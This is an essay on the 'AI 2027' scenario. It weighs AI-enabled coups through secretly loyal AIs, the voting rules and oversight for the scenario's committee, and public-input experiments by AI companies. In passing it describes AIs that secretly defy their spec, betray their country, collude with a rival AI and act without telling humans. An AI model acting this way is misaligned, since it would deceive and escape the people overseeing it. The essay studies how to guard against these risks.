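The committee in *AI 2027* has two of these advantages by design, because the AIs openly obey it and nobody else has equally capable AIs. Its rules mainly guard against a member gaining the third, AIs that are secretly loyal to that member.

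Forethought warns against training powerful AI to defer completely to a committee, even one that only interprets the AI's rules. If a supreme court suddenly claimed the right to make laws and run the government, the army would probably ignore it, but an AI trained to accept all of a committee's rulings would accept a similar claim from the committee.

However, the dates in *AI 2027* suggest that the committee would still need human soldiers at first. In May 2028, a month after superintelligence arrives, the robot army is still much smaller than human armies. Members who wanted to seize power would have to persuade or deceive many soldiers, which a superintelligence might do well, or wait for more robots.

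Davidson sees a further obstacle for a company. A modern army would use hundreds of specialised AI systems, and the company would have to make enough of them secretly loyal to it without military reviewers noticing. But he thinks 10 per cent could be enough if the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

### Elections that stop mattering

People in power can ignore an institution without abolishing it. Hadshar told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025 that she doesn't expect a country like the United States to take away the vote. She imagines political parties choosing candidates with the help of biased AI from large technology companies. Voters without jobs would support whoever offered the best benefits, while a few oligarchs decided foreign policy and investment. *AI 2027* describes a similar America in 2029, which holds regular elections while a tiny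 circle of people controls the AIs.

This makes the third step more plausible, because the committee could keep its power without doing anything that looked like a coup. The public would have no obvious moment to resist.

Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent, roughly the same as his estimate for an AI takeover, and calls the number "very made up". He expects a few companies to control the best AI and their leaders to want somewhat more power. As an example, he cites Elon Musk, who he says changed the instructions of the chatbot Grok to promote political views Musk liked.

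Davidson is less sure that a leader would do something as extreme as planting a secret loyalty, or that it would work. He suggests a 40 per cent chance for each, which gives 16 per cent for both, or about 10 per cent if there is a 60 per cent chance that the other conditions hold. While explaining this, he wondered whether his estimate was too low, because a company and a president could each attempt a coup. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success would be 19 per cent.

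History is a limited guide to these numbers, partly because no leader has ever had the help of a superintelligence. Military coups are very rare in mature democracies, but elected leaders in countries such as Venezuela and Hungary have gradually removed the checks on their power.

### Would anyone stop them?

In *AI 2027*, the committee members restrain one another, partly because some have principles and partly because any of them could become a whistleblower. But whistleblowing only deters people if someone outside the committee can still act on it. If Congress and the courts lose their power, the members' checks on one another become weaker too. A majority could also win over the dissenters by offering them a share of power, or purge them.

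Close rivals would be a better safeguard. Several companies with similar AI could audit one another's models for secret loyalties, and an army could buy from all of them so that no single company controlled most of the army's machines. Forethought argues that if one project has a long lead, nobody else may understand its methods well enough to check its work. In the slowdown ending, the merger of the American companies removes this safeguard.

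DeepCent remains as a rival, but it doesn't restrain the committee for long. Its AI secretly offers to betray China in return for resources in space, and Safer-4 accepts. A rival's AI can protect people from the committee only if its own goals lead it to, or if someone else controls it.

Almost everyone would lose from such a concentration of power, including many rich and influential people, so they have good reason to resist it. Hadshar accepts this as a serious objection. But she worries that AI could confuse people about what was happening until it was too late, and that workers replaced by AI could no longer threaten to strike. She told Qureshi that she wouldn't bet on everyone suddenly becoming sensible, because that hasn't happened before.

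Resistance is most likely to work early. As long as nobody knows who will control the most capable AI, even a powerful executive should want safeguards, since he could easily be one of the losers. By November 2027 the committee members know they are among the winners, so any safeguard that depends on their self-interest would have to be in place before then.

### One project or several?

A merger can reduce the risk of an AI takeover. The merged companies no longer race each other, so they can spend more time on alignment, and one project may be easier to protect from spies. But a merger also increases the risk of a human power grab, which may outweigh these benefits.

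Suppose that when several companies compete, the risk of an AI takeover is 20 per cent and, if humans keep control, the risk that a small group seizes power is 5 per cent. The chance of avoiding both is 0.8 × 0.95, or 76 per cent. A merger that halves the risk of an AI takeover to 10 per cent raises that chance as long as the risk of a power grab stays below about 16 per cent.

These figures are invented, and the calculation treats the two disasters as equally bad. Someone who thinks human extinction is far worse than dictatorship would accept a larger risk of dictatorship. But a dictator with loyal AI might never lose power, so the usual hope that bad regimes eventually fall may not apply.

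Davidson told AXRP that a well-designed central project might reduce the risk of a coup, because so little restrains the companies today. He thinks several regulated companies would be safer still. But they might race each other, so this arrangement works best if the regulator can limit how fast they go.

If more people share control, any of them could leak secrets or give a rival access. But people can share control of an AI without being able to copy it. A member of Congress could question the model through a monitored system and read the logs without handling its weights. Forethought recommends sharing many dangerous capabilities this way, with access for auditors, the executive and the legislature, while keeping military capabilities more restricted.

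Some safeguards reduce the danger from one group but increase it from another. Hadshar points out that an audit for secret loyalties can stop a company from planning a coup, but it would also find a hidden switch the company had installed to stop a president's coup. Government oversight makes a company coup harder but may make it easier for officials to abuse the AI.

### Rules for a safer committee

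Voting rules are useless if one member can bypass the vote. Forethought's proposals therefore include assigning different stages of AI development to separate human teams, and designing security to withstand attempts by even senior executives to get around it. After training, several trusted parties could each keep a digital fingerprint of the model so they could detect any later tampering. An AI should also refuse to plant secret loyalties, no matter who asks.

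If those measures work, the size of the committee and its voting rule start to matter. The table shows the chance that different committees would approve a power grab, and the chance that they would approve a sensible change to the AI's instructions. It assumes that members decide independently.

| Votes needed | Power grab, if each member is 20% likely to agree | Power grab, if each is 50% likely | Sensible change, if each is 70% likely |
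|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 0.6% | 38% | 85% |
| 11 of 20 | 0.06% | 41% | 95% |
| 6 of 10 executives and 6 of 10 officials | 0.004% | 14% | 72% |
| 15 of 20 | Under 0.001% | 2% | 42% |

A larger committee is much safer when most members are reluctant, but no safer if a crisis or a very persuasive AI makes half of them willing. Requiring a supermajority still helps in that case, but it also blocks more than half of the sensible changes. If members could vote again each week, a sensible change would need an average of 2.4 rounds of voting under the 15-vote rule and just over one under the 11-vote rule. That delay is small in ordinary politics but long when a rival is a few weeks behind.

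Requiring a supermajority is also dangerous when the proposal is to stop something. If shutting down Agent-4 had required 15 votes, six members could have kept it running. A better rule might let any five of the 20 members order a short pause and require 15 to change the Spec or give the AI new powers. But if each member had an independent 20 per cent chance of wanting a pause at a given meeting, at least five would want one 37 per cent of the time. The committee would probably need to limit how often the same group could order a pause.

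Requiring a majority of both executives and officials helps only if the two groups are independent. In *AI 2027* the President sits on the committee with several of his allies, and he could presumably dismiss many of the other officials. Members chosen by both parties in Congress would be harder for him to control. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that Congress can't appoint officials who exercise executive power, so these members might be able to watch and advise but not vote. Senate confirmation would avoid that problem, but it can take months. Most of this delay would come before the committee started work, which is a good reason to appoint its members before a crisis.

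Logging instructions takes very little time, because people can read the logs afterwards. But in February 2028 OpenBrain runs 400,000 copies of Safer-3, each thinking 75 times as fast as a human, which is equivalent to 30 million people working without a break. Only other AIs could read all their work, and the committee members would have to trust those AIs. Reading an order afterwards is also too late if the AI has already done something irreversible. Forethought suggests logging most research and letting it proceed, but requiring several people to approve the riskiest work in advance. An outside body should also receive the logs, since members who act together have no reason to report themselves.

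The committee's most worrying feature in *AI 2027* is that nobody else ever has to renew its power. Congress could address this by creating the committee for 90 days at a time, after which the AIs would take no new orders from it unless Congress voted to extend its authority. The period would have to be short because superintelligence arrives only six months after the October vote. Frequent renewals would take up Congress's time, and a deadlock could halt OpenBrain's work while DeepCent caught up.

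Renewals can also become routine. American presidents have extended the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979, and Congress has let them. Requiring Congress to vote for each extension would be stricter, because deadlock would then end the committee's power instead of prolonging it. But the deadline would do little to constrain the committee if its members could delete it from the Spec. OpenBrain would have to train the AIs to enforce the deadline even against the committee, and the members could not then extend their own authority in a real emergency.

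## Democratic legitimacy: attempts to give the public a say

The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* decides for about eight billion people, nearly all of whom had no part in selecting its members. Even if it votes to slow down, never abuses its power and leaves everyone better off, whether it was entitled to decide for them depends on what makes a decision legitimate.

On a procedural view, a decision is legitimate if the people it binds took part in it, or authorised whoever made it, under rules that treat them as equals. On a results-based view, it is legitimate if it serves those people well. A surgeon who successfully operates on a patient without her agreement meets the second standard but not the first. The patient is healthier, but most people would think the surgeon had wronged her.

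Decisions about AI are hard to judge by their results, because the committee has to vote before anyone knows the results, and the members who vote to race also expect things to go well. Someone who cares only about results may still want more people to take part. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues point out in *Democratic AI is Possible* (2025) that a common justification for democracy is that many people together can make better decisions than a few.

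### Who counts as affected

A popular democratic principle is that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that this is hard to apply, because who is affected depends on what the group decides, which depends on who is in the group. For example, a town council's vote on a factory affects people downstream only if the council approves the factory. Goodin concluded that the principle must cover everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which would give nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything.

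That is unworkable for a factory permit, but it fits the vote on Agent-4 quite well, since one of the committee's two options could kill everybody. Even then, children and people not yet born can't vote.

Ovadya and colleagues suggest a narrower test, in which the case for a public decision is stronger when the decision helps or harms outsiders, when they can't reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the expense of asking them. The decision to keep using Agent-4 meets all three conditions, while the choice of a chatbot's tone meets them only partly, because an annoyed user can often switch to another chatbot.

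### The emergency argument

The usual defence of letting a small group decide is that an emergency rules out ordinary democracy, because the evidence is too sensitive to publish, the decision can't wait, and few people understand it. Similarly, a surgeon may operate without consent on an unconscious patient who is bleeding to death. But that permission covers only what can't wait, depends on what the patient would probably want, and ends when the patient wakes up.

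The appeal to secrecy is the weakest part of this defence. Publishing a model's weights could help thieves, but the committee's hardest question is not secret: how much risk of an AI takeover is worth running to keep a lead over China. The safety team's memo is also public by the time of the vote. Officials can still share details that must stay secret with a few outsiders. For example, US law lets the president limit briefings on the most sensitive covert operations to eight congressional leaders from both parties.

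Speed is a more serious problem. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, in which 150 randomly chosen people wrote policy proposals, took about nine months, but humans in *AI 2027* have about two months. Informing people and letting them argue with one another takes much longer than asking them questions. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* reports that in 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week.

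The researchers know more about Agent-4 than voters do, but the executives and officials on the committee also depend on those researchers, and the researchers disagree. Once the experts have given their estimates, somebody has to decide how much risk to accept, and knowing how to train a model gives nobody special authority to make that decision. The experts also don't have to work for the company. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than either industry or the federal government to deal with AI guardrails.

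In *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, OpenAI offered tools and training to the bodies that oversee governments' use of AI for national security. This could help, but overseers who learn about AI from OpenAI may overlook the same problems the company does.

The forum post *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* proposes a sensible division of labour between officials and a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, who hear evidence and deliberate. An assembly would be bad at diagnosing a technical incident but good at judging which risks society should accept. It could therefore set limits on emergency action in advance, let officials act quickly within them, and review afterwards whether officials had kept to them. The officials' authority would expire after a set time, so they would have to come back for more if the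 emergency continued.

A small group may well have to act first in a crisis, but that doesn't explain why it should do so without prior authorisation. In *AI 2027*, nobody outside the White House and OpenBrain authorised the group beforehand.

### A thousand Americans write a constitution

Landemore, a political theorist who designs citizens' assemblies, complains that *AI 2027* treats the public as people for elites to protect and leaves out what they want from AI. The AI companies had already tried to find out what the public wanted.

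Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution, a set of principles its staff wrote for how Claude should behave. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 Americans to produce another. A survey company chose participants to match the adult population by age, gender, income and geography. The organisers screened out people who hadn't read about generative AI or discussed it with family and friends, because the task had confused people in earlier trials.

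Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that the organisers asked participants to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants voted on proposed rules and could then add their own. Of the 1,127 statements they contributed, 275 remained after moderation. The organisers removed duplicates and nonsense, but also "The AI should report illegal activity", because the model had no way to report anything. That proposal looked more relevant in July 2026, after hundreds of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and none had told a human.

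To protect minorities, the organisers used software that sorted participants into two groups according to how they had voted. For each statement, they multiplied the two groups' rates of agreement, and they kept the highest-scoring statements. The cut-off turned out to be 0.723. A statement with 90 per cent support in one group and 80 per cent in the other would have scored 0.72 and just missed it.

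This method keeps only what people agree on. It left out, for example, whether AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights, because the groups couldn't agree. A question that split both groups 60–40, the way the committee split over Agent-4, would have scored only 0.36. The method works for drawing up a list of principles, but it couldn't have settled whether to keep using Agent-4.

The public's constitution shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's and put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. Anthropic then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well at maths and language, and the one trained on the public's constitution was less biased in all nine categories of a standard test.

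Anthropic hadn't promised to adopt any of the public's principles. Ovadya and colleagues report that it used one of them to train a model it released. But Landemore notes that a small internal team wrote Claude's January 2026 constitution, with input from outside experts and Claude but none from the public.

### OpenAI's surveys and Meta's forums

OpenAI's 2023 programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, funded ten outside teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop ways for the public to help set rules for AI behaviour. OpenAI said at the outset that the experiments were not meant to be binding, at least for the time being. According to OODA Loop, OpenAI's Collective Alignment team grew out of this programme.

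OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and everyone had to be able to read English. Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI compared their choices with those of an AI applying the Model Spec and found that the two agreed about 80 per cent of the time.

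Where survey participants disagreed with the Model Spec, OpenAI's researchers and AI models proposed changes to it. The company's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. They considered dangers that the survey hadn't raised, such as large-scale political manipulation. That was reasonable, but the review left the final decision entirely with OpenAI, which didn't check the finished proposals with the participants.

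The programme next produced a public dataset. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) compiled about 15,000 criteria for judging answers to 986 prompts, including many that the participants had written themselves. In a follow-up study, 982 people, most of them from the original survey, preferred the answer that scored higher on these criteria a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Hitzig and colleagues stress that the criteria represent the participants' views and not OpenAI's, so the company can reject them. Yet OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents collective alignment as a way to "help keep humanity in control of how AI is used", which is a lot to claim for a non-binding survey.

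Meta's community forums involved more people and more discussion. Landemore reports that in 2022 nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries met in small online groups to discuss harassment in Meta's virtual reality platform. Meta ran two forums on generative AI in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 people from several countries. Participants discussed what chatbots should tell users about themselves, how to handle cultural sensitivities and how to treat users' data. Ovadya and colleagues write that Meta intended these forums to be representative, but that their conclusions only informed its policies and products, and Meta had no obligation to follow them.

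### How much power the companies gave away

Ovadya and colleagues offer a scale, the Democracy Levels, for how much of a decision an organisation has handed to a democratic process.

| Level | What the public process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The Oversight Committee's vote on Agent-4 |
| 1 | Advises | Anthropic's public constitution; Meta's forums |
| 2 | Writes a decision that takes effect unless the company vetoes or amends it under rules set in advance | Anthropic's experiment, if the company had fixed its grounds for rejection beforehand |
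| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The same experiment, if Anthropic had promised to adopt the result |
| 4 | Makes binding decisions whenever a set condition is met | An assembly that must approve each model above a certain capability |
| 5 | Also decides when and how the public makes decisions | A permanent system of public bodies that check one another |

Ovadya and colleagues don't assign OpenAI's survey a level, but it belongs at level 1. All three companies therefore moved up one level and kept the right to ignore the public's answers.

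A higher level isn't always more democratic. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding rulings on individual posts, which puts it at level 4, but Meta didn't design it to represent the public. Binding a company to a bad process can also be dangerous, because the company may have to carry out a decision that badly informed or manipulated participants would regret.

### Farrell's objection

The political scientist Henry Farrell thinks these experiments leave out most of politics. In Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, he argues that companies consult the public on questions the companies find tiresome, but not on those that affect their profits, such as who decides whether to release a new model and who gets the money. He sees real democracy as a struggle between groups over power and resources, which at its best stays peaceful and produces some fairness and good policy.

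Drawing on the theorist Hanna Pitkin, Farrell argues that a panel resembling the public can provide information about what the public thinks, but the public hasn't authorised it to act and can't hold it to account. Its members have probably dispersed by the time anyone wants to complain about its conclusions. He doesn't think the organisers are cynical, and says many are idealists who have to fight for resources inside their companies.

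His criticism fits the three companies' experiments. They mainly concerned how a chatbot or an online platform should behave, and none let the public decide whether to train or release a model. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, points out that OpenAI proposed "mechanisms for public input" after lobbying Newsom to veto SB 1047. That bill would have given an elected official a way to stop a dangerous model. The outsiders who changed something important, such as the attorneys general who reviewed OpenAI's restructuring, had legal powers that the panels lacked.

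But a struggle between organised groups favours people who can afford to organise, and AI companies can afford it better than almost anyone. Somebody in Kenya who might lose her job or her life to American AI has no lobbyist in Washington. A panel chosen by lot at least gives a voice to people whom no organised group represents. The obvious response to Farrell is to give such a panel some power, so that companies have to bargain with it.

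*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans who would train for three months and serve for two years. The council would select three constitutions from those submitted by AI companies, researchers and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. A company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three.

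This would have mattered to OpenBrain, which relies on its defence contract. It still wouldn't have solved the problem of Agent-4, which already had the Spec but didn't share the goals in it. The public also needs a say in what happens when a model ignores the constitution.

### Judging the 6–4 vote

Both of the committee's votes have weak procedural legitimacy. Voters did not choose OpenBrain's leaders. The officials have some authority because they serve an elected President, but the people who voted for him had never heard of Agent-4. Judged by results, the vote to slow down does well and the vote to race does about as badly as possible, though the members couldn't be sure of either outcome.

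The vote to slow down is nevertheless much easier to defend. Racing exposes everyone to a serious chance of death without asking them. Slowing down leaves most people roughly where they were and gives a more representative body time to take over, so a group can be justified in choosing it even if it has no right to set the course of AI development for everyone.

This defence has limits. A pause can also lead to deaths, by delaying medical treatments or by letting a more reckless rival take the lead. The committee goes well beyond pausing when it builds a superintelligence that obeys the committee's members. Even if the emergency excuses the vote in October, it can't excuse the next six months of decisions, which the committee could have put to Congress.

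### Before, during and after

A legitimate version of the committee would need most of its authority before the crisis. Congress would create it by statute and decide who appoints its members. A citizens' assembly could recommend a default rule for Congress to enact, such as requiring a company to stop using a model for research if there is credible evidence that the model is deceiving its developers, until independent evaluators clear it. Under such a rule, the company would have stopped using Agent-4 for research in September, and the committee would have needed a majority to restart it.

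During the crisis, the members would hear from experts who don't work for OpenBrain and brief a few legislators from both parties. They would publish their votes and reasons, leaving out only the details that could help an attacker. They could order a pause on their own authority, but the pause would expire after a fixed period unless Congress extended it. They would need wider approval before letting work continue after a serious warning, because that decision might be impossible to undo.

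Afterwards, an independent body would check whether the committee had stayed within its limits, and Congress could replace the members or rewrite the rules. That works for a pause, but in the race ending nobody is left to conduct a review, so a promise to be accountable later can't justify taking the risk.

Another reason to hold the assembly early is that AI might corrupt it. Landemore wants to begin with a worldwide consultation through the chatbots that hundreds of millions of people already use, because nothing else is fast enough. She admits that the models aren't neutral, and cites an *Economist* investigation that found some are more secular or individualist than any society on Earth. If the consultation ran through OpenBrain's public assistant, which has secret instructions to promote AI, the committee would learn very little about what people wanted.

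### Can one country decide for the rest?

Even a perfect American process would leave out about 96 per cent of humanity. To include the rest, Landemore proposes a series of national assemblies leading to a global one. She expects the resulting document to have the same force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments face some consequences for ignoring.

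In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang give a more practical reason for a global assembly. They argue that companies and countries will slow down only if they believe their rivals are slowing down too. Amodei and Altman have promised to admit outside evaluators, but those evaluators can't provide that assurance, because the laboratories hire them and set the thresholds they apply. Landemore and Tang want an assembly independent of both laboratories and governments. In *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) reported that organisers were already setting up a global assembly, though it would begin with climate change.

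It would be hard to give such an assembly binding power. If it had 1,000 members allocated by population, about 40 would come from the United States and more than 170 each from India and China. The US government would be very unlikely to let the assembly overrule it, and the Chinese members might not feel free to disagree with their own government.

One country's public can supply part of the authority for decisions about AI. An act of Congress could make a pause legitimate, because Americans don't need anyone's permission to stop their own companies from endangering foreigners. But Americans can't consent to that danger on behalf of people in Kenya or India. Those people's governments could consent by treaty, with more authority if they were democracies. Under Plan A, each time the United States and China raised the limit on AI capability, they would be accepting a risk on everyone else's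 behalf.
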